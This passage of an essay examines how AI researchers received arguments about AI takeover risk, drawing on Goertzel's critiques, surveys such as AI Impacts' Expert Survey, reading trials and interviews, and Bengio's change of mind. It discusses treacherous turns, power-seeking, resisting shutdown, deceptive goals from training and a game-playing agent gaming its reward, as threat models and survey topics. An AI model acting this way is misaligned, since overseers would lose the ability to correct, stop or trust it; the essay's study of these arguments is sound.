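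Muehlhauser also tried a much more conciliatory tone than that of the comments on Goertzel's blog. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) begins with what the two agree on, including that involuntary death is bad and that powerful technology has put humanity on a risky course. They then debated a version of the paperclip maximiser that made Mickey Mouses instead. Goertzel still thought it very unlikely that a superintelligent mind would pursue such a stupid goal, and he said so again three years later.

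### Goertzel on Bostrom and Yudkowsky

Goertzel returned to the subject in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), which discusses Bostrom's *Superintelligence* together with *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, a collection of Yudkowsky's blog posts. The comparison is unusually direct evidence because the same researcher, with the same knowledge and interests, judges both versions of the argument. Goertzel is not a typical reader, however, because he had worked with both camps and his own AGI project had a lot to lose if either persuaded governments to restrict the field.

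He concludes that Yudkowsky had already put forward all of the book's big ideas. He credits Bostrom with arranging them systematically, with the rigour of a good analytic philosopher, and with distinguishing what is best for an individual from what is best for humanity. Delaying AGI by several centuries, for example, might matter little to the species but a great deal to someone hoping it will cure ageing. He thinks Yudkowsky often has more depth and nuance than Bostrom, and argues elegantly that short summaries of human values lose their meaning outside human culture.

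Goertzel's complaints about Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's styles are almost opposites. He says Yudkowsky tends to write for young enthusiasts who want to belong to an exclusive club of very bright people. Bostrom, he says, writes for sober adults but hedges so carefully that it is hard to argue with him. When Bostrom writes that a "broad spectrum" of intelligent agents would seek survival and resources, Goertzel asks whether this means 90 per cent of them or 0.01 per cent. Yudkowsky's wording is more extreme, but it at least makes the claim clear. Goertzel also finds that Bostrom argues carefully that disaster is possible and then writes as if it were likely. Bostrom has a chapter on whether doom is the "default outcome" but none on whether utopia is.

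Academic hedging makes a claim more accurate if the author is unsure, but readers can still come away with a stronger belief than any sentence in *Superintelligence* supports. In 2010, Goertzel named Bostrom among the well-informed people who rejected the Scary Idea. By 2015, he thought Bostrom had written its most rigorous version. Bostrom may have become more worried, or Goertzel may have misread him the first time, which is easier to do when an author writes cautiously.

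Most of Goertzel's objections apply equally to both authors. He accepts that the orthogonality thesis might be true in principle, but points out that thermodynamics also allows a person's head to reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken. He argues that future AIs will not be random picks from the space of possible minds, because people will build and teach them. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the thesis as a forecast, but it leaves open how reliably teaching works.

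Goertzel also argues that AIs that protect their goals might lose to AIs that don't. Suppose one system can build any successor it can think of, while a rival can build only successors that share its goals. The first system has every option the second has, so its most powerful possible successor is at least as powerful as the second's. If competition works this way, the winners will not be the goal-preserving machines that Omohundro and Bostrom describe. But the example gives little reason to think people would be safer, since it selects successors for power alone. Goertzel thinks such a simple contest is unlikely, and uses it mainly to show that self-preservation is a less obvious outcome than it seems.

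His most practical suggestion was to run experiments on AIs well below human level to find out what conditions produce a treacherous turn. He saw no reason to think one especially likely. Researchers have since studied deception and resistance to shutdown in real systems, which makes this part of the argument less speculative than it was for Bostrom or his critics in 2015.

Goertzel judged that Bostrom's arguments for the Scary Idea were no stronger than those of Yudkowsky's institute. He had answered the forum version in a blog post, but he answered the book in an article of more than thirty pages in a peer-reviewed journal. He also called the book a huge win for Yudkowsky's side, because it had appealed to Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, none of them AI researchers, and had helped persuade Musk to give $10 million for safety research.

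### Forum authors in respectable venues, and professors outside them

A good publisher evidently did not solve the problem by itself. Yudkowsky wrote his 2008 chapter in much the same manner as his forum posts, but Oxford University Press published it. Russell and Norvig cited it in their textbook, which is more recognition than most of his posts received. But the AAAI panel's interim report doesn't mention it, and two years after it came out, Goertzel still could not find a clear argument.

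MIRI's workshop papers had more effect. The 2015 paper on off switches that Yudkowsky co-wrote presented a technical problem in a form researchers were used to, at a meeting they might attend, and Russell's group cited it. Its academic style alone doesn't explain its better reception, because readers also had to accept much less than they did with the Scary Idea. They could work on the mathematics without believing that extinction was likely. Goertzel found the theorems of MIRI's young mathematicians interesting but thought none of them yet had any practical use.

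In January 2013 the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price argued in the *New York Times*, rather than on a forum, that the dangers of a possible singularity deserved study. Dechter (2013), in *Is AI scary?*, a post on a Princeton research group's blog, replied that he was "not remotely worried" and mentioned the many months he had spent toiling over his own AI algorithm. Price's professorship and the newspaper's reputation brought the argument to Dechter's attention, but he trusted his own experience of how hard AI was.

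Kruel had also interviewed Michael Littman, a reinforcement learning researcher at Brown University. In January 2015, six months after Bostrom's book appeared, Littman called the enslavement or destruction of humanity by superintelligent machines "purely science fiction" (Polhemus, 2015, *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*). One of his reasons was that many of the problems intelligence has to solve are NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. If solving a problem of size *n* takes 2ⁿ steps, a machine that becomes a million times faster can handle problems only about 20 units larger in the same time, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million.

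This is a serious objection to the idea that faster machines must become enormously more capable. It is a weaker reason to feel safe, because people face the same difficulty and get by with approximate answers, and a machine needs only better approximations to outdo them. Littman took the same tone ten years later when he said "Programs are not in charge, they're programs" on a podcast from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii, 2025).

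Yudkowsky returned to a general audience in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. A large trade publisher issued the book, but Yudkowsky and Soares kept the parables and the blunt claim of the title, and did not try to sound like Bostrom.

Their central analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, yet people ended up wanting sweet food and sex, and invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Similarly, training that rewards an AI for being helpful might produce a machine with other desires that happen to lead to helpful behaviour only during training. Unlike in the Midas story, this can go wrong even if the designers reward exactly the right thing. The analogy is imperfect because engineers, unlike evolution, can deliberately examine and retrain a machine. How much that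 helps depends on whether they can recognise the wrong desires in time.

Soares's interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking covered how far this analogy holds, what deceptive behaviour by existing AIs reveals about training, and whether the "death sentence" is a realistic prediction or a worst case. Goertzel had put a similar question to the institute in 2010, but he had only arguments to go on, whereas by 2025 an interviewer could ask about the behaviour of real systems. Even a much warmer reception for the new book would therefore be poor evidence that researchers had come to accept forum style.

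### What the forums contributed

The forum writers failed to persuade most of the researchers who answered them before 2014, but they were also working out many of the arguments in public, where anyone could criticise them. Bostrom would have had much less to draw on if they had waited for peer review.

The forums also reached people who went on to do technical work. Christiano, who had worried about Kruel's questions, later helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training AI on people's judgements that made modern chatbots practical. Shane Legg, another of Kruel's interviewees, co-founded DeepMind and ranked AI as the greatest threat to human survival. The forums may not have caused these careers, since people already interested in AI risk would naturally have gone there. But established researchers' replies are not a full measure of the forums' influence.

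Some people who entered the field also disagreed with parts of the forum view. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts and found more opposition than expected to traditional positions, such as the view that a takeover by misaligned AI is the main threat, though many of the 17 held those positions.

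## What surveys of AI researchers show

The people who publicly argued with Bostrom, Russell and the forum writers had strong opinions and were willing to put their names to them. Surveys also reach researchers who never published on the subject. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI series is especially useful because its organisers showed machine learning researchers a passage by Russell in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and asked the same questions about it each time.

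### The Expert Survey and its Russell passage

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the series. Its lead researcher is Katja Grace, who had questioned part of Bostrom's takeoff argument on LessWrong. In each round, her team wrote to people who had recently published in leading AI venues.

| Round | People invited | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | 22% |
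| 2022 | A random half of the authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | Authors at five conferences and one journal, including NeurIPS and ICML | 2,778 | 15% |

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe how they tried to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views to their 2023 survey. They offered everyone $50, and their invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Each respondent received a random selection of the questions.

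AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reproduces in full the Russell passage, which comes from his 2014 contribution to the Edge discussion. Russell first says that the main concern is a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". He then argues that the machine's objective may not match human values, which are hard to pin down, and that any sufficiently capable system will act to preserve itself and gain resources so that it can complete its task. He ends by saying that variables left out of the objective can be pushed to extremes, which he compares to the stories of the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas.

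On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander called Russell's passage basically the standard argument of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, put in a normal-sounding, unthreatening way. (He disclosed that he was dating the survey's lead author.) The arguments only partly overlap. Russell's passage doesn't mention a fast takeoff or extinction, and the worst outcome it names is a "highly undesirable" solution. A researcher could agree with every sentence and still reject most of *Superintelligence*. The passage also combines a misspecified objective with instrumental convergence, so a respondent who accepted one and doubted the other had no way to say so.

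### Answers from 2016 to 2023

The organisers asked whether the argument points at an important problem.

| Answer | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| No, not a real problem | 11% | 5% |
| No, not an important problem | 19% | 9% |
| Yes, a moderately important problem | 31% | 32% |
| Yes, a very important problem | 34% | 41% |
| Yes, among the most important problems in the field | 5% | 13% |

The share who considered the problem at least moderately important rose from 70 per cent in 2016 to 86 per cent in 2023, when 1,322 people answered. Even if only 100 had answered in 2016, chance variation in the sample would be about 9 percentage points either way, too little to explain a rise of 16 points. Grace and colleagues show the 2022 answers only as a chart, but they report that researchers already saw the problem as more important, more urgent and harder than in 2016.

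Opinion changed more on whether to work on the problem now. In 2016, 63 per cent thought this less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and by 2023 only 30 per cent did. But those who thought it more valuable were still a minority of 31 per cent, and the remaining 39 per cent thought it about equally valuable. Difficulty may be part of the reason, since 57 per cent considered the problem harder than others in the field. Exact figures from all three rounds are available for some questions:

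| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's problem is more valuable to work on today than other AI problems | 8% | 27% | 31% |
| Society should give AI safety research a higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Median probability that AI better than people at every task turns out extremely badly, for example by causing extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Most of the change in the first two rows had happened by the summer of 2022. ChatGPT came out that November, and the well-known open letters about AI risk followed in 2023, so neither can explain that change. *Human Compatible* came out between the 2016 and 2022 rounds, but AI also improved a great deal in those six years. AI Impacts did not ask whether respondents had read either book. The first round came after *Superintelligence*, so the series can't show what researchers thought of the argument before Bostrom's book made it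 famous.

Researchers became more willing to call the problem important and to support work on it, but on the whole they did not become more pessimistic. The figure in the last row stayed at 5 per cent, and the average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 per cent in 2022 to 9 per cent in 2023.

Bostrom's argument about takeoff did not gain support in the same way. AI Impacts also asked some respondents about the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI doing research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In both 2016 and 2023, 29 per cent thought the argument likely to be broadly correct. If progress in AI had made researchers more receptive to every argument about risk, this share should have risen too. The contrast fits Alexander's suggestion that Russell's weaker claim is easier to accept, but the comparison is rough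 because one question is about importance and the other about probability. The organisers also named Russell as the source of his passage, but attributed the intelligence explosion to "some people".

Researchers probably found Russell's claim that any capable system would seek power less convincing than the other half of his passage. In 2023, the organisers listed eleven traits and asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of them in 2043. The median respondent considered only one, taking actions to gain power, less likely than not. Respondents' answers on the passage as a whole may therefore understate their doubts about power-seeking.

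The change of venues in 2023 is a smaller problem than it looks, because 58 per cent of that year's respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and their opinions were very similar to those of the whole sample. But Grace and colleagues' detailed comparison covers forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones, not responses to the Russell passage.

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked other forum users for newer figures, and Grace replied in July 2025 that the results should be out soon. As of early December 2026, AI Impacts does not appear to have published them. The latest published answers on Russell's passage are therefore three years old and predate the wide use of AI agents.

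### Dietterich's objection

Tom Dietterich, the former AAAI president who had asked what experiments could test an intelligence explosion, received a survey invitation in 2023 and declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some require respondents to assume that people will eventually build a machine better than humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He thinks almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion, and he doubts that most respondents analyze the risks carefully before answering.

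Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it, because the organisers had asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts receives money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that has made AI risk one of its main causes.

Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she also argues that the results are not due to a higher response rate among people worried about AI. In 2023, 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey, so few can have left in protest after starting. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of superhuman machines gave a median probability of 5 per cent for human extinction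 or something similarly bad, the same as the whole group.

That is good evidence about who replied, but Dietterich mainly objected to what the questions assume. Grace makes a stronger point when she says that the answers are rough guesses and are mainly useful for disproving the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

The Russell question avoids one of Dietterich's complaints, because it does not tell respondents to assume that anyone will build such a machine. But respondents read one side of the argument under the name of a famous professor, with no reply from anyone like LeCun, and three of the five possible answers begin with "Yes". The 86 per cent agreement in 2023 may overstate support for these reasons. They can't explain the rise since 2016, because the organisers used the same passage and answers in both years.

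Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and suspected that busy senior people would often do the same. AI Impacts found that authors with more than 1,000 citations replied at 69 per cent of the usual rate. Those who did reply held much the same views as everyone else. Among them, 59 per cent gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5 per cent, compared with 58 per cent of all respondents. Mitchell also noted that the organisers had left out the main AI ethics conferences, whose authors might have put less weight on extinction and more on present harms.

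The 2022 round included a small, informal test of whether the names and logos on the invitation affected replies. Grace used various affiliations, including Oxford, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, Yudkowsky's institute MIRI and AI Impacts, and left some invitations without any. The logos made little difference, and between 8 and 9 per cent of people replied to each combination before she sent reminders. Among the named affiliations, Oxford alone had an especially high response rate and Oxford together with Bostrom's institute an especially low one, which she attributes to chance. The results suggest that MIRI's name did not put off many researchers, but the evidence is weak because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time, and answering a survey is a much smaller step than accepting an argument.

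### Concerns that researchers put down to misunderstanding

AI Impacts also asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstandings of AI research. In 2023, 55 per cent of the 671 respondents said "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". In 2022 the figure was 59 per cent.

If both groups of respondents represent the same population, at least 41 per cent of researchers hold both the view expressed in these answers and the view that Russell's problem is important. This is because 86 per cent hold one view and 55 per cent hold the other, and 86 + 55 – 100 = 41. The two views look hard to reconcile, but the likely explanation is that the question refers to "people's concerns" without saying which people. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents were thinking of the general public. A researcher can believe that the public is afraid of the wrong thing and that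 Russell has identified a real problem.

In 2016 the organisers also asked what the most important misunderstandings were. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) sorts the 74 written answers into categories, some of which overlap. Thirteen respondents thought people underestimated how far away human-level AI was at the present rate of progress, while only two thought powerful AI would arrive sooner than people expected. Eleven objected to the idea that AI would control people or come into conflict with them, and seven said fiction influenced people too much.

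These answers suggest that researchers who dismissed public fears more often disputed the forecast than compared the fears to science fiction, the comparison that had annoyed Bostrom. The categories may understate the role of films, however, since six more respondents complained that people expect AI to be sentient or like a human, an idea that could easily come from the cinema.

### Concern without the vocabulary

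*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey by Severin Field, covered ideas from the forums more directly. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and received 111 replies. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and another 9 per cent were AI safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme that Field also took part in.

In his summary, Field reports that 78 per cent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though his detailed results give 77 per cent. But 43 per cent of respondents agreed that people generally overstate such risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Agreeing that researchers should be concerned therefore does not always mean accepting the books' conclusions.

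Field's detailed results show that 21 per cent of respondents knew the term instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 16 per cent knew a little about it, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it. He also writes that only 21 per cent had heard of the term, but by these figures at least 37 per cent had. Eight per cent had good knowledge of Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition.

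More than ten years after *Superintelligence*, most of these researchers knew little of its vocabulary. Some of the ideas were more widespread. Of the respondents, 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, and only 35 per cent thought people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. Omohundro and Bostrom described an instrumental motive, which is not quite the same as a drive that emerges spontaneously. Field's respondents may have picked up the conclusion without the reasoning, from Russell, the news or their own work.

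AI Impacts found a link between familiarity and worry much like the one in Field's sample. In 2023, 71 per cent of the respondents who had thought a lot about superhuman machines gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 per cent chance, compared with 34 per cent of those who had thought little about them. As in Field's sample, people may have thought more about the subject because they were already worried.

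### Why only 3 per cent named existential risk

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to write down the one thing that worried them most about AI. Only 3 per cent gave priority to existential risk. The team concludes that AI researchers are much more "normal" than the public debate suggests.

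Ananya Karanam, who did most of the work of sorting the answers, gives the details in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. She used about 50 categories:

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI, including superintelligence | 2.0% |
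| Loss of human agency | 1.0% |

Russell's problem belongs mostly under alignment and control, which Karanam counts separately from existential risk. The last four categories total 10.4 per cent, close to the share for malicious use. The true figure is probably somewhat lower because some answers fall into more than one category. It is still a small minority, but about three times the headline figure.

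*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026) shows how widely experts' concerns vary. The 272 experts in the study could each pick three of 24 risks as their top concerns for 2025 to 2030. Even so, under 27 per cent picked weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice.

The London survey is also less likely to represent the field. According to AI Impacts, it had a response rate of 4 per cent and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. AI Impacts runs a rival survey, so it has an interest in the comparison. Even a much higher response rate, though, would probably not have made existential risk the most common answer. In AI Impacts' own 2023 survey, 86 per cent of respondents thought false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by an AI with the wrong goals ranked only seventh out of eleven scenarios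 by the share of respondents who considered it an extreme concern.

The surveys do not contradict one another, because one researcher could consistently hold all of these views. She could think that Russell has found a very important problem and that AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing human extinction, while also believing that people's concerns about AI come largely from misunderstanding. She might never have heard of "instrumental convergence", or have only heard of it. Her greatest worry could be something other than extinction, perhaps misinformation, because it is happening now and she is nearly certain it will get worse.

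Someone who ranked dangers by probability multiplied by harm might put the 5 per cent chance of extinction first. In 2017, Alexander was surprised that so few researchers who accepted Russell's argument treated the risk as a priority. He suspected that some of them avoided the conclusion because acting on it would make them look strange. They could also have had the better reason that even a very serious danger is a poor subject for research if nobody yet knows how to make progress on it.

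### No forum version for comparison

The three Expert Surveys don't show whether Russell's wording or reputation made the argument more acceptable. Every respondent who saw the argument saw it in his words and under his name, so the surveys can't separate the effects of the reasoning, the wording and his reputation. To separate them, someone would have to show similar researchers the same argument as the forum writers put it, which none of the surveys did.

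Field came closest, because he randomly assigned his respondents to read one of four texts and asked about their views before and after. One was an extract from the same 2014 piece by Russell. The others were a well-known warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and, for comparison, a *Wired* news article about AI misuse that did not mention existential risk.

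Readers found Russell's extract the most convincing of the four. But concern about AI rose only slightly after the readings, and Field could not show that any of the texts had changed opinions. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, so he could have detected only a large effect. None of his texts came from LessWrong or the earlier mailing lists, and they differed in subject as well as style. Russell's extract may have done best because it was the most careful, because readers respected Russell, or because it made more modest claims than Aschenbrenner's.

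## A reading trial and researchers' own accounts

In 2022, the Stanford researcher Vael Gates and the machine learning researcher Collin Burns ran a small pilot in which they gave machine learning researchers several texts on AI risk and asked what they thought of them. Severin Field later did the same. Gates also spent the spring of 2022 talking researchers through the arguments one by one. A few researchers have since described whether and how the books changed their own views.

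### Eight introductions to AI safety

*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) reports how randomly selected authors from leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) rated eight introductions to AI safety. About 28 people read or watched all eight, which the organisers expected to take three and a half hours. Participants rated each item from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. The table lists the items from most to least preferred on the three ratings combined.

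| Rank | Item | Author's background | Place in the reading order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, *More is Different for AI* (blog series, opening posts) | Machine learning professor | 3 |
| 2 | Vael Gates, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* (talk) | Psychology and neuroscience | 7 |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* | Language-processing professor | 1 or 2 |
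| 4 | John Schulman, *Frequent arguments about alignment* | Machine learning researcher, OpenAI | 8 |
| 5 | Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* | AI professor | 1 or 2 |
| 6 | Paul Christiano, *Current work in AI Alignment* (talk) | AI safety researcher | 6 |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* | Analyst at a grant-making foundation | 5 |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (talk) | Philosopher | 4 |

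Second and third place were close, and so were fourth and fifth. Steinhardt averaged 5.7 for liking alone and Gates 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. A forum reader calculated that a gap at least that large would appear 29 per cent of the time even if researchers in general liked the two equally. The calculation treats the two sets of ratings as coming from different people. Comparing each person's two scores would be a more sensitive test, but Gates did not expect that difference to be significant either. By the reader's method, two items would have to differ by nearly 0.6 of a point for chance to be an unlikely explanation, so small differences in rank mean little.

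In their written comments, participants repeatedly asked to hear from AI researchers and asked for realism and empirical evidence in place of speculation. They disliked philosophical approaches and a focus on existential risk or fear.

Participants did not favor an academic style. Steinhardt's posts came from his own blog, and Schulman's piece, which readers rated about as highly as Russell's, had been posted on LessWrong. Carlsmith's talk, which finished last, condenses a long report that argues for the danger premise by premise, much as Chalmers had argued for the intelligence explosion. The complaint about philosophy is also odd, because Steinhardt defends thought experiments and argues that machine learning researchers undervalue a philosophical way of thinking about future AI. Participants may have objected mainly to hearing philosophy from philosophers.

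The author's field predicted an item's ranking better than its style did, though not perfectly. Four of the top five items were by people who worked in AI or machine learning. But Christiano, who had helped develop the training method behind modern chatbots, came sixth, and Gates, who is not an AI researcher, came second.

The items also made different claims. Cotra and Carlsmith argue most directly that AI could end humanity, while Steinhardt says little about it, so participants may have preferred items with weaker claims. Gates (2022) is evidence against that explanation, because the first 23 minutes of the talk make the case for extinction risk much as the books do. Gates starts with a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. Its designers rewarded it for points, and it circled in one corner collecting bonuses instead of racing. Gates then quotes Bostrom on instrumental goals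 and Russell on fetching the coffee, and concludes that people may get only one chance to build such a machine correctly.

In the other 25 minutes that participants watched, Gates reports what machine learning researchers had said in interviews, including their objections. Participants came from the same conferences as the interviewees, and may have found the argument easier to accept from someone who had listened to their colleagues. They also knew that Gates was running the survey and had not yet paid them, but Gates doubted that this made much difference because they seemed happy to criticise.

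Everyone went through the material in the same order. The two favourites came third and seventh, so the ratings did not simply rise or fall as people got tired, but Carlsmith's talk came straight after Steinhardt's posts and may have suffered by comparison. A text's ranking also depends on what else is on the list. Field's readers found an extract from the same Russell piece the most convincing of four texts, but here the piece ranked fifth of eight, against newer work mostly written for machine learning researchers.

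Gates and Burns did not test either book or ask whether participants had changed their minds. Participants agreed with Russell about as much as with Gates, but they liked Gates's talk more and learned more from it. The ratings therefore can't show which item would have persuaded the most people to take the risk seriously, because people might agree strongly with a text without changing their minds.

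### Two arguments, asked separately

Gates's interviews come closer to testing the arguments. In February and March 2022, Gates spoke for 40 to 60 minutes with each of 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. The Expert Surveys had combined misspecified objectives and instrumental convergence in one question, but Gates asked about them separately. The first question was whether highly intelligent systems would fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and the second was whether such systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Both questions included the claim that this would be dangerous.

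| Argument | Researchers with an answer | Called it valid at some point | Called it invalid at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems will miss their designers' intentions | 95 | 55 | 58 |
| Systems will resist being shut off | 91 | 55 | 51 |

In the final count, researchers agreed with the two arguments about equally often, although Gates had reported much less agreement with the second in the talk, which came before the full analysis. The columns overlap because some researchers gave different answers as the conversation went on. At least 55 + 58 – 95 = 18 researchers called the first argument both valid and invalid, and at least 15 did so with the second. The figures are rough because one person sorted most of the answers, without a systematic second check. Among the academics, 44 per cent accepted both arguments at some point.

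Those who rejected the first argument often said that normal progress would solve the problem, that testing would catch it, or that perfect alignment was unnecessary because people are not perfectly aligned with one another either. Those who rejected the second mostly said that designers would not write such an objective and that humans or other AI systems would monitor the system. LeCun had made the last two points to Russell in 2019, and they were evidently common in the field.

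Opinion also varied by speciality. Only 30 per cent of the reinforcement learning researchers rejected the argument about designers' intentions, compared with 58 per cent of those who worked on language. The two groups rejected the shutdown argument at similar rates, 42 and 45 per cent. These percentages come from about 19 and 11 people respectively, so the gap on designers' intentions may be due to chance. If it is real, a plausible reason is that reinforcement learning researchers write reward functions and had seen programs like the one in the boat race, whereas in early 2022 nobody in either group had seen a system resist being switched off.

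In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates finds that people who did not expect very general AI to arrive hardly ever worried about the risk. Three-quarters of the interviewees said at some point that it would arrive. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments (a rank correlation of 0.37 among 67 people), and those who accepted them had, on average, more highly cited work. Gates compared many pairs of variables without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of these links may be accidental. Still, they are some evidence against the idea that only marginal figures in the field accepted the arguments.

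The interviews also seem to have changed some minds. Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers five or six months later, and 82 replied. Of these, 51 per cent said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work, though none of that 15 per cent had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview.

Field's short readings had produced no detectable change, so an hour's conversation may be much more persuasive than a text. Gates often answered objections as they came up. But the interviewees were reporting on themselves to the person who had argued with them, and there was no comparison group who had talked to Gates about something else. The interviewees were also unusual from the start. Gates recalls that fewer than 5 per cent of the invited conference authors responded, and this low response favoured sociable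 people who had time to spare or wanted the money.

### Papers, blog posts and alarm

Marius Hobbhahn argued the case for AI risk to other academics while he was a student and then a doctoral researcher in Tübingen, Germany. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) draws on between 100 and 200 conversations, most of them with PhD students. He found people more open to the subject than he had expected. They took him less seriously when he opened with extinction, but became curious if he started with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to see what happens inside a neural network.

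Two of his observations look inconsistent with the Gates and Burns trial. He usually did well with Cotra's way of explaining how deep learning could go wrong, which ranked seventh of eight in the trial. This may be because in conversation he could leave out extinction until someone asked. He also says that researchers tended to take papers seriously, even ones no journal had reviewed, but not blog posts. Researchers in the trial preferred a series of blog posts to everything else.

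Academic form may affect whether researchers read something at all but matter less once they are reading, which would reconcile the second pair of findings. Participants in the trial had agreed to read all eight items, whereas Hobbhahn was sending links to busy people who could ignore them. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, publication by Oxford University Press may have helped Bostrom mainly by getting researchers to open a book whose contents they would have skipped on a forum.

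Hobbhahn also found professors and postdoctoral researchers the most dismissive, though he had spoken to only a handful. This does not necessarily contradict Gates's finding about highly cited researchers, because Gates's sample was mostly PhD students and other junior people, so the highly cited researchers in it may not have been senior. Hobbhahn suggests that professors have more to lose if their research area turns out to be the wrong one, and that they have seen enough hype to distrust claims about powerful AI. They may also have deferred less to a student.

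Even people who agreed with him that the problem was serious rarely did anything about it. Many preferred to relabel their existing research as safety work. They knew that young academics have to publish, and that colleagues might not take papers on AI safety seriously. He eventually stopped trying to convert people and instead explained why some researchers worry. He writes that someone new to the problem who is pressed to agree can feel as if Jehovah's Witnesses are at the door or a stranger is selling them a fake handbag. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Harvard, similarly likens academics' suspicion to what people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

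Saphra now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" among students. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. Hobbhahn had noticed by 2022 that the conversations were getting easier. He thought that his explanations had improved, that respected academics had begun to associate themselves with the subject, and that AI had become good enough for people to picture the danger.

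### Yoshua Bengio's change of mind

The best-known researcher to describe such a change is Yoshua Bengio, who had moderated between Russell and LeCun in 2019. He writes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he read and evaluated *Human Compatible* before it was published. The book made him more aware that people might lose control of superhuman machines, and he followed Russell's argument. But he still believed AI research was on a good path. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, that its benefits would come first, and that nobody could design safety measures for systems whose workings they could not yet guess. He was glad some people studied the problem, and carried on with his own work.

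When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he first looked for its failures and found them easily, but within a month or two he was impressed. GPT-4 followed in March 2023. It was clearly better at deliberate reasoning, the ability he had spent years trying to add to neural networks, and it apparently had no fundamentally new design. He revised his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence, signed the open letter calling for caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4, and started reading more about AI safety.

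Bengio mainly changed his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive. If he had earlier spread his expectations evenly over the next 200 years, he would have given it a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years. His new forecast gave it at least a 90 per cent chance. That change would have multiplied his estimate of the near-term danger by at least nine, even if he had accepted no new premises from Russell. He was probably not unusual in tying his concern to his forecast, since Gates's interviewees also rarely worried unless they expected general AI to arrive. Russell had insisted that a distant danger can deserve work now, and Bengio seems to have agreed in principle without feeling that he should do the work himself.

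Bengio blames himself for that. He writes that he had understood the argument intellectually but had not taken in what it meant for his career, and that he had been "looking the other way". He says people want to think their work is good and find comfort in reassuring arguments. He also mentions often thinking about a grandchild, then 20 months old. A sceptic could reply that strong feelings can lead people to exaggerate a risk as easily as to dismiss it. Bengio more or less grants this. He says bias probably still affects his own thinking and asks people on both sides to examine theirs.

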